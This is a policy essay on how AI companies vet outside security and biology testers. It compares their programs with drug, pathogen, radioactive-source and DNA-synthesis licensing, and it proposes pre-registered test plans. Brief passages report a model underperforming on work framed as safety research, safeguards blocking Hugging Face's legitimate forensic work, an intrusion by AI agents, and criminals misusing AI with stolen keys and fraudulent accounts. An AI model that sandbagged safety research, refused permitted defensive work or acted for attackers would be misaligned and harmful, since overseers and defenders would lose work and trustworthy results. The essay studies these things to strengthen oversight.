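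Honest members can lose access as well. Individuals who turn off the security settings, or no longer have a suitable key, may have to verify their identity again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI admits that it removed some individuals from Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, and they had to reapply. Its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

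### Anthropic, Google and the programs for biology

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and confirming that a flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers exploit development and authorized break-ins, and is available to up to 75 people in an organization. Specialized Access covers the riskiest authorized tests, such as those on power grids or flight operating systems, and is available to up to 25 people. Anthropic works with the US government to review each applicant for this tier.

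Anthropic publishes a list of the evidence it accepts. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have been in business for at least a year and have two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, because Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently.

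An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October 2026, adds that the company considers whether somebody could force an organization to share its access, and that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are sensible, since someone else can gain access to a dangerous model through an honest company.

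Verified customers do not necessarily get a more capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which the company reserves for vetted users, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. Riley mentions that Google also gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

For biology, OpenAI relies more heavily on institutions. It asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a related program for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI weighs their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic's main safety policy in 2025 allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if vetting, monitoring and stored logs made up for the difference.

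A virus has no owner who could consent to a test, so an institution's mission and safety record are reasonable substitutes for consent. These criteria suit a university virology laboratory better than an independent evaluator, who may have no laboratory and may want to learn whether a model helps novices too much.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The most trusted outside testers now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

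OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

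These arrangements are a big improvement on the few days of sending queries that Charnock and colleagues described. They are also a better check on the tester than an application form. An impostor would have to fool the people he works with every day, and they could notice if he copied files that his project did not need.

The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though, because a regulator sends examiners whether or not the bank wants them, whereas AI companies choose whom to invite. A company also has good reason to remove a working exploit from a report, but it could remove an embarrassing result and call it confidential, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the difference. Reports should at least show where the company made a redaction and give a general reason.

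Government institutes are also trusted testers. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

### What older licenses check

Governments have long licensed research on dangerous drugs and germs, and the European Union recently began vetting researchers who want data from online platforms. All three systems involve checks on more than the individual researcher.

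American researchers must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration before they work with a Schedule I drug, such as heroin or LSD. In the traditional application, they describe their qualifications, workplace, security arrangements and research protocol, and state how much of each drug they need. The federal health department judges the researcher's competence and the merits of the protocol, while the drug agency considers whether the drugs might be diverted to illegal use. Researchers who later want a larger amount have to ask again. A 2025 law created a quicker route for some projects, including certain federally funded ones.

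The Federal Select Agent Program controls pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, including the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory registers for specific agents, work and a location, and government inspectors visit it. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law excludes fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes, among others. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether employees are suitable, both before and after they start. Some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to the drugs that treat it, need separate approval. Researchers may hold small amounts of some toxins without registering.

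Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The data must be necessary for studying the serious social risks that the law covers, such as threats to elections. A national regulator decides whether researchers qualify. A platform can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator rules on the objection.

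| System | Person | Site | Protocol | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule I drugs | Qualifications and record | Registered address and its security | Health department reviews it | Amount of each drug |
| Dangerous pathogens | FBI check | Inspected laboratory | Registered work, with extra approval for some experiments | Exemptions for small amounts of some toxins |
| EU platform data | Affiliation, independence and funding | Arrangements for protecting data | Regulator judges whether the data are necessary | Only the data the study needs |
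| OpenAI's and Anthropic's security programs | Identity, and for organizations also their business and security work | Approved accounts, and stricter security in higher tiers | General description of the work | Not among the published criteria |

The AI companies give protocol and quantity the least weight in their programs. This makes sense for a security team that uses a model every day and cannot predict next month's attacks. An evaluation is more like a drug study, because it has a question and a number of trials. Dana, the hypothetical researcher with 100 old software flaws, could explain her question and number of trials in a paragraph, and a reviewer could compare the two. The reviewer should care more about which flaws she uses than about how many exploits she makes.

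### What a credential can and cannot certify

Credentials certify up to four things about a tester:

- identity: the person is who they claim to be;
- competence: the person can do the work;
- affiliation: a particular organization employs or supports them;
- accountability: someone can find them if they misuse their access, and they or their employer would have something to lose.

Proof of identity is weak evidence of honesty, because criminals can also prove who they are. Its main use is to make the other checks possible and to stop a banned user from returning under another name. Competence can make an impostor more dangerous. A certificate in offensive security shows that the holder can break into computers, which a professional thief can also do. Still, competent testers are less likely to cause an accident, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence of competence.

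Checking affiliation might have exposed the GTG-1002 operators. Accountability probably prevents more misuse than the other three, because most people with a known address don't want to risk their careers. It deters people much less if their government will protect them.

None of the four shows what a person intends to do today. A tester at an accredited firm who decides to sell an exploit still has the same passport, certificate and job. A perfect identity check would miss him, as would the British system of naming authorized testers. A company therefore still has to watch what verified users do.

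### How independent testers could get access

The strictest programs leave out many of the people who found problems uninvited. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software must deal with whatever flaws the models find. He welcomes a head start for selected defenders but wants the rest of the software world to be ready when similar models become widely available.

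Individuals can get some access. Anthropic invites independent researchers and open-source maintainers to apply for Defense Access and aims to decide within two days. OpenAI admits individuals to Blue. But neither company accepts individual applications for the tier meant for exploit development, which Dana's test requires, though a large company with a weaker research plan could apply.

If Dana got that access, she could use a model with fewer safeguards to learn what the technology is capable of. She would still have to test the public product to find out what a criminal could get from it, and she might need a safe harbor to keep her account open while she did.

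Longpre and colleagues suggested sponsorship as a way to protect researchers' accounts, and it could also admit people like Dana to the higher tiers. A university or other sponsor would give her a monitored account and risk losing its own access if she misused it. OpenAI already proposes something similar, hoping to reach small hospitals and water utilities through trusted intermediaries. Anthropic allows managed services, in which an approved firm's employees use Claude on a customer's behalf and the customer receives a finished report but never the model's raw output. A sponsor could run Dana's 100 tasks in the same way and give her only the success rates, so that she never possessed an exploit. But a sponsor that depends on an AI company for access may avoid researchers who are likely to embarrass the company.

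Companies could also increase access in stages. Anthropic already gives qualifying organizations a lower tier of access while it considers their application for a higher one. Individuals could get a similar path beyond Defense Access, starting with exploits for old flaws on isolated computers that the company controls. If Dana handled them carefully and reported her results, she could move on to newer flaws. The EU's law offers a precedent, because some researchers outside universities can get publicly accessible platform data without qualifying for internal data. But a patient impostor could behave well until he reached the highest tier, and years of careful work with old exploits would not show that someone should get help with a virus.

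Appeals would help people whom a company rejects by mistake or for a bad reason. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the second application. In the American drug system, a researcher can ask for a hearing if the agency proposes to refuse a registration. AI companies have a fair reason not to explain every check, since doing so would teach impostors what to fake. They could instead give the full reasons to an independent reviewer, who would tell the applicant only which requirement they had failed.

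## Whether checks on identity and credentials keep impostors out

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a test in which investigators applied for trusted access under false identities. Investigators have run such tests on other organizations that control access, including nuclear regulators and DNA suppliers. The fake applicants usually succeeded when nobody checked their story against an independent source.

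### Fictitious companies and radioactive material

Construction companies, hospitals and oil drillers use equipment that contains small radioactive sources. A terrorist could put the same material in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. Buyers in the United States therefore need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or from one of the states that issue licenses in its place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested this system three times with companies it made up.

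*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) registered two companies that existed only on paper, then sent nearly identical applications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a state regulator. An NRC examiner phoned with corrections and asked the company to certify that its machines would return to its office between construction jobs. The company had no office, but the investigators certified this anyway, and the NRC issued the license about four weeks after they applied. The NRC's guidance suggested 12 checks, such as looking the company up online, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them. The state examiner said she would visit before deciding, so GAO withdrew that application.

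Two suppliers then agreed to sell the fake company more material than its license allowed, relying on an altered copy of the license. One said it did not confirm licenses with the NRC. The NRC suspended its licensing program while it decided what to fix. A subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee urged the agency to reconsider its presumption that applicants were honest. The agency later told examiners to drop that presumption and visit every applicant they did not know.

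For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators invented three companies and rented an empty space for each. They did nothing to make the spaces look like businesses, to test whether a visitor would notice. Two regulators refused to grant a license. One asked for a state business license the investigators could not produce, and then could not confirm the work history of the company's supposed radiation safety officer. The other wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business." The third regulator's official accepted promises to build secure storage and hire qualified staff, and handed over the license at the end of the visit.

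The regulator that made the mistake had the longest application form of the three and a satisfactory rating in its latest review. One of the two that refused had recently been under closer supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. A long form therefore can't replace an official who asks awkward questions and checks the answers. Three applications are too few to estimate how often a fake company would succeed, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. GAO had also made the test easy for the regulators by leaving the office unfurnished, and an impostor with money could have furnished it.

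In a post on the NRC's blog, White (2016) stressed that GAO had succeeded in only one of three attempts. The NRC gave inspectors more training, but its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* maintained that the agency's licensing rules "remain adequate."

In the third test, reported in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators bypassed the regulators and sent forged licenses to suppliers. Two suppliers shipped radioactive material, which GAO refused on delivery. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because someone spotted the forgery. GAO wanted the NRC to immediately require suppliers to confirm such licenses with the regulator. In Harris's *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials, prompting push for nuclear licensing reform*, an NRC spokesman responded that sudden extra requirements could harm medical, academic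 and industrial users.

The NRC chose to write a new rule instead, but in March 2024 its commissioners could not agree on the draft. As of March 2026 they had done nothing further. More than 18 years after the first test, suppliers of this class of material still did not have to ask the regulator whether a license was real, which may be the easiest check in the system.

### The 1918 influenza orders

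Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested companies that make DNA to order. In 2023, with law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. From some companies they also ordered fragments of the gene for ricin, a poison. Each fragment was legal to buy and harmless by itself. The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a nonprofit that had no laboratory.

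Voluntary American guidance at the time advised a company that recognized such a sequence to ask the customer's institution to confirm a legitimate need for it. Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence of authorization, because it had noticed the ricin, and it then sent the influenza fragments without comment.

Edison and colleagues ordered again from eight American suppliers several weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have spoken to the companies. This time the researchers did not try to disguise the sequence. All eight suppliers shipped influenza fragments, and none asked who the customer was.

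The results do not show how many suppliers missed the sequences and how many recognized them and shipped anyway. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose companies screen orders voluntarily, told the team that they had recognized the sequences but shipped the fragments because they were legal. They also had no way to see what the customer was buying from other suppliers, and said that if they demanded authorization, customers would go to less careful competitors.

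A likelihood ratio puts a number on what such a check is worth. It measures how much more often a piece of evidence, here the fact that someone passed, appears with genuine testers than with impostors:

LR = P(pass | genuine) / P(pass | impostor)

If genuine applicants always pass, the ratio of their pass rate to that of impostors is 1 / (1/3) = 3 in GAO's 2016 test, where one impostor in three passed. In the DNA test it is 1 / (36/38), or about 1.06. A ratio of 1 would mean that passing is no evidence of honesty, so passing the DNA suppliers' checks was almost no evidence of it.

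Both figures are rough, partly because the license test was so small and partly because neither test included genuine applicants. Nobody knows how many genuine applicants the same checks would have turned away. The research group EBRC planned to fill part of this gap with a study in 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan to send suppliers orders from several kinds of customer, for sequences that vary in risk. The results do not appear to be public.

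### What changed for DNA suppliers

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that in 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a fragment of smallpox DNA to a London house. The American government responded to such concerns with voluntary guidance in 2010. In October 2023 it strengthened the guidance to recommend that suppliers verify every customer's identity and check the legitimacy of anyone ordering a worrying sequence. A 2024 framework would have made screening a condition of federal research money, but an executive order overrode it in 2025.

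On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a replacement DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must verify customers, screen orders and report flagged orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency, will test suppliers with simulated attacks instead of relying on their assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

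The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. The customer in the 2023 test was a small nonprofit, so a real impostor in that position might escape the policy by avoiding federal money. Esvelt still welcomed the policy as a step that would make DNA harder to misuse, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called it real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

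A legal duty seems to change suppliers' behavior. Edison and colleagues report that after France publicized its rules on DNA fragments in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools they had previously declined even when they were free.

### Impostors whose papers are in order

GAO's fake companies failed when an official tried to confirm a false claim. Some impostors make no false claim that such a check could expose, because the account, degree or job they present is real.

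An impostor may use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request so the company knows whom to bill, and it works for anyone who has it. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

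Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits of stealing a key, since the thief's activity appears to come from the key's owner, who could have passed every identity check. Another criminal group tricked people into completing genuine identity checks on other companies' services and then took over the verified sessions.

OpenAI requires individual members to use physical security keys, which protect sign-ins but not an API key that a programmer has left in public code. OpenAI also accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from approved internet addresses. This is a better defense against the misuse of a leaked key, but it doesn't protect against a thief who is already inside the customer's network.

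Someone with real qualifications may also use them for purposes other than safety testing. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates in a university school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted roughly 50 organizations. It also looked for unknown flaws in security products and tested them in its own laboratory, as a genuine researcher would. A call to the university or the former employer would have confirmed the students' backgrounds.

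One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, many employers would take the attacker's record as proof of good character. Anthropic accepts a public credit for finding a flaw as supporting evidence when a testing firm applies for Red Team Access. Such a credit is good evidence of skill, but this case is a reason not to treat it as evidence of honesty.

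Aleksandr Kogan had better research credentials than any of these. He was a psychologist at the University of Cambridge in 2014, when about 270,000 people installed his personality-quiz app on Facebook. Facebook said he had presented it as a research app for psychologists. The app also collected data about users' friends, bringing the total to as many as 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan's company passed data to the group behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook said this broke its rules.

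Kogan denies deceiving Facebook and has said that the app's terms openly allowed him to sell the data and that Facebook never objected. Even on his account, checking his academic post would not have shown Facebook where the data was going. Facebook found out from a newspaper in December 2015. That year Kogan also asked a university ethics panel to let him use the data in academic research. The panel examined how he had got the data, which his job title could not show, and turned him down because it thought the users and their friends had not properly consented.

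A trusted insider can do more harm than an impostor. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, acting alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at an army laboratory in Maryland, and he had helped the FBI analyze evidence early in the investigation. He died by suicide in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

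There are serious doubts about that case. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but more than 100 people had access to that material, and the FBI relied partly on other evidence, such as his unexplained late nights in the laboratory, to rule out the rest. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. GAO later criticized how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Whether Ivins was the culprit matters less for the value of credentials, though. If the spores came from that flask, someone with legitimate access probably sent them or let them get out.

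Another panel, which reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records, concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. American laboratories now assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous agents. These assessments are more thorough than any check an AI company is known to make on its customers, but they still depend on colleagues noticing and reporting problems.

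### Whether anyone has abused trusted access

No published case appears to involve someone who passed the checks for OpenAI's or Anthropic's programs and then misused the access. But Anthropic says some groups have sought restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach the model failed.

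The company's newer and more powerful Fable and Mythos models appear in only one case in the report. That case involved illicit distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model.

This is mildly encouraging but weak evidence that the vetting works. OpenAI's program is only ten months old. Outsiders cannot inspect either company's logs, and Anthropic picked its cases because they were notable or new, so nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from them. The Fable and Mythos models also have their own safeguards, which may explain this result more than the application form does. And an impostor who got through and was careful afterwards would look like a legitimate user in the records.

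### Genuine users whom the models refused

Safeguards can also block legitimate security work. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recounts that in July 2026, the safeguards on commercial models blocked the first attempts by Hugging Face's security staff to do forensic work on the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Hugging Face is a well-known company with an obvious reason to ask, so it would probably pass any identity check, but it would have needed to pass before the intrusion. Even Anthropic's two-day target for individual applications is slow for somebody whose systems are under attack. Companies that might need this help should apply before anything goes wrong, and an AI company could offer known organizations provisional approval within minutes.

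A case in biology is harder to judge. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments. The story does not identify the applicant, who may well have been a genuine virologist.

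Verifying the applicant would not have settled whether to help, because a real scientist at a real institution can propose an experiment nobody should do. A funding agency would review the experiment as well as the scientist. Here the AI company was making part of that judgment, probably with much less information than the agency would have.

Even testers a company fully trusts may get poor help from its models. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on work presented as safety research.

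These individual cases and experiments do not show how often companies turn away honest people. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish that rate, since they know how many applicants they reject and how many of those succeed on a second try. Without such figures, a company may come to favor whichever mistake gets it into less trouble. The DNA suppliers clearly had more to fear from refusing a good customer, who could take the order elsewhere that afternoon, than from accepting a bad one. An AI company that fears being blamed for an epidemic may instead turn away honest applicants.

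### Which impostors credentials stop

Credential checks work best against people who have no evidence for their story, such as the GTG-1002 operators. The check can be simple. One of GAO's fake companies failed partly because an official tried to confirm a single employee's work history.

These checks should also greatly hinder abuse that requires many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes a distillation campaign against Claude that used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes the campaign to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. If each account had needed its own government ID, live selfie and security key, the campaign would have cost far more to run. The added cost would be small for a spy who needs only one good account.

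A government that wants such an account can issue a genuine passport and set up a company that really does security work. The useful defenses against an account thief are secure sign-in, limits on where requests can come from, and quick cancellation of stolen keys. An AI company has to look at how the student with a second purpose or the dishonest employee uses the model, because nothing on the application form was false.

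The more dangerous the task, therefore, the less a company should rely on credentials. A verified identity and some monitoring are probably enough for finding flaws in ordinary software, but not for help with a dangerous virus, because even one person doing what the FBI believed Ivins did would be too many. For that work, the company should also examine the experiment and limit what any one person can take away.

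AI companies could test their checks the way GAO did. They could pay an outside group to send in fake testing firms, some with an empty office and some with a convincing one, along with a similar number of genuine applicants, including independent researchers with no institution behind them. This would measure both how often the checks accept impostors and how often they reject genuine testers, which neither the license tests nor the DNA orders did.

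## Whether a test plan filed in advance exposes a false purpose

A company can examine an experiment more easily if the tester pre-registers it, which means filing the question, method and limits with someone else in advance. This commits the tester to one dated explanation, which a reviewer can compare with what the tester then does. In the whaling case, the judges could compare the planned catch with the actual catch only because Japan had put its targets in writing beforehand.

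Filing test plans in advance works best against excuses invented after the act. Where testers normally file plans, a person who first mentions research after his arrest has to explain why he filed nothing. An impostor with no research background has to write a plan that an expert will believe. A genuine researcher with a second purpose can write an excellent plan, and is exposed only if he departs from it and somebody notices.

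### What a tester should file

Several proposals for AI testing already include pre-registration. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the kinds of harm under study, the failure rates the test could detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

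These proposals are meant to stop developers from reinterpreting inconvenient results. To expose impostors as well, a filing needs limits on the dangerous material. Dana, the hypothetical researcher with 100 old software flaws, might file this:

| Item | Dana's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often can the model write a working exploit for a flaw that the software's maker has repaired, to within 10 percentage points? |
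| Model | Name and version, used through the public product with its normal safeguards |
| Least harmful method | Explanations alone would not answer the question. Each exploit may only leave a harmless file on Dana's own disconnected computers |
| Maximum output | One attempt at each of 100 listed flaws, with no password theft and nothing that spreads |
| People | Dana, and one colleague who checks the scores |
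| Stopping rule | Stop after 100 tasks, or at once if the output might work against current software |
| Storage | One encrypted disk, which stays in Dana's office |
| Destruction | Delete all exploits within 30 days of the last task |
| Reporting | Success rate to the developer and the public; any new flaw to the software's maker and the reviewer within 24 hours |

Each entry is specific enough that a reviewer could show Dana had broken it, which would be impossible if she had promised only to store the exploits "with appropriate care." The entry on method also requires her to consider safer alternatives before the test, which Japan could not show it had done.

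### A departure from the plan

Suppose a university sponsors Dana's account and has a security expert read her plan. The expert notices that many people still use unpatched versions of four of the programs on her list, so Dana replaces those four and starts testing.

After the 37th task, the model writes that the maker's repair looks incomplete and that the current version may have the same flaw. Dana's stopping rule applies, so she stops. She tells the maker and the expert the same day and files an amendment asking to run one check on her own copy of the current software. The original plan stays on file unchanged, and the amendment has its own date and reason. The expert agrees, on condition that she deletes the exploit once the maker has a copy. The check succeeds, and Dana then runs the remaining 63 tasks.

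At the end, the expert counts 100 tasks and one approved check. The model succeeded in 41 of the 100 tasks, which gives the precision Dana promised. Dana deleted the exploits two weeks late and didn't mention it. The expert records this as a lapse, but it is no reason to think she had another purpose.

An impostor who filed the same plan would have to decide after the 37th task whether to report the flaw. If he reported it, the maker would repair it and he would have much less to sell. If he kept quiet, he would break a rule he had written himself. Were his silence discovered later, he could not claim that he had misunderstood what was expected of him, though the plan itself would not reveal the sale.

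### Proving that a plan existed without publishing it

Dana may not want to publish her list of flaws or show it to the AI developer, which could train its model on those tasks before she starts. If she publishes a cryptographic hash of the list before testing, she can prove later what she planned.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. For the word "hello" the string begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3, so even a tiny change to a plan produces a different string. Cryptographers designed the function so that nobody could feasibly recover a file from its hash, or find two files with the same one. Dana would use it as follows:

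1. She adds a long random number to her plan and computes h = SHA-256(plan + random number).
2. She sends h to an independent registry, which publishes it with the date.
3. After the test, she gives the reviewer the plan and the random number.
4. The reviewer computes the hash again. If it matches h, the plan existed by that date and Dana has not changed a character.

Without the random number, someone who suspected Dana had used one of a few standard plans could hash each one and look for a match. The date has to come from the registry because she can set her own computer's clock to any day.

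But anyone can hash a bad plan, and an impostor could register hashes of 20 different plans and later reveal only the one that best fits what he did. A registry can make this harder by tying each hash to a verified person and requiring that person to reveal every plan they hashed. Even then, reviewers can't object to a dangerous method in a plan they haven't read. For a risky test, a reviewer therefore has to read the full plan before the work starts, and the hash only keeps it secret from everyone else.

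### AI evaluations with registered plans

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested whether language models help novices with biology, shows that researchers can pre-register a dangerous-capability evaluation. The team filed its plan with AsPredicted, a public registry, before the participants began in June 2025. It later filed a detailed statistical plan, before the analysts knew which participants had used the models. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using public random numbers from NIST, drawn at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody could quietly choose who got the models.

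The team also limited the danger by giving participants harmless stand-ins and tasks that did not connect into a usable process. Advisers on biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication before approving it. Two funders each had a representative on that advisory board, so it was not fully independent.

Even so, Hong and colleagues made three changes to the plan. On the second day, they introduced an easier standard for moving past the first task because so few people had met the original one. After the trial, they cut the amount of harmless virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original amount because participants had received too little material to make more. They also replaced a statistical test that did not suit such a small number of successes. They disclosed all three changes, so readers can judge the reasons.

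Researchers have also registered plans for less dangerous AI tests. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, exact prompts, pass marks and scoring programs before collecting any data. They kept the files in git, a system that records every change, and did not edit a filed plan even when they later found a flaw in it. A git record is more convincing when someone else holds a copy, because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history.

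*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a stricter method, intended to limit p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result). The researchers registered their protocol on March 25, 2026, with rules for which future models would qualify, and then ran it on six models released afterwards. They could not have chosen prompts to suit those models' answers, because the models were not yet available.

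Such plans are still rare. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a standard protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. But a developer writes that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found no pre-registration in the records of 635 benchmarks. The developer is seeking money on Manifund, a funding website, for a tool that makes such filings tamper-evident, and so has an interest in showing that the tool is needed. Most benchmarks are also harmless, so the figure does not show how often people register dangerous tests.

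### How often researchers follow their plans

Medicine has much more experience with registration. Many countries require researchers to register clinical trials and state in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure. Otherwise, a team could measure 20 things and report the two that made the drug look good.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each report with those the researchers had named before the trial, and counted a change as correct if the researchers declared it in the report. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that needed a correction. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared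 as new.

All five journals had endorsed guidelines that prohibit this. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. A registry is of little use unless someone has both the job of comparing plans with results and the power to act on what they find.

Psychologists have done no better at following their plans or disclosing changes. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined the first studies to earn a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, which did not review the plans. They could not check 11 of the 38 plans, four because they could not clearly identify or find the final version and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis. Of the 27 studies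 they could check, two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every departure, and 24 had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers (28%) in a later sample had followed their plans or disclosed every change.

Most of these researchers were presumably honest, so an undisclosed departure is poor evidence of a false purpose. Suppose that genuine AI testers are as careless as the psychologists, and that every impostor departs from his plan in secret. The likelihood ratio for an undisclosed departure is then:

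LR = (24/27) / 1 ≈ 0.89

A ratio of 1 would mean the departure was no evidence. The real figure for AI testers could be quite different, because Claesen and colleagues studied people new to pre-registration and counted small slips, including possible typing errors in the plans.

A reviewer should therefore pay most attention to departures that give the tester something a criminal would want, such as a more dangerous exploit, a new target or a copy that should no longer exist. Dana's late deletion is one of these departures, but a two-week delay is much less worrying than a hidden copy. No study appears to have measured how often honest AI testers exceed the limits in their plans, so nobody can yet give a likelihood ratio for these departures.

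The plans that Claesen and colleagues could not check are a bigger problem, because an impostor can be vague on purpose. The remedy is to reject vague plans before testing begins. Some journals already review plans in advance, under a format called a registered report, and promise to publish the study whatever the results.

### Plans that someone else has to approve

Before penetration testers try to break into a client's systems, they normally agree with the client on rules of engagement. These cover which systems they may attack, the permitted methods and hours, whom to call in an emergency, and what happens to any data they find. The client has good reason to read the rules carefully, because its own systems could crash. But the documents have to agree with one another, and in the Coalfire case they did not.

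Research on risky germs has no such client, so someone else has to read the plan. American policy on this changed on July 20, 2026, with the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," which broadly means making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with potentially serious consequences for society. Research that only might do this can still get money after a review:

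1. Before applying, the lead scientist states in writing whether the project might fall into either category.
2. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution make an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee has at least five qualified members, none with a conflict of interest.
3. If the funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, including changes to the experiment that would keep it from becoming prohibited research.
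4. A federal review body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. After funding, the committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.
6. If the work may have become prohibited research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

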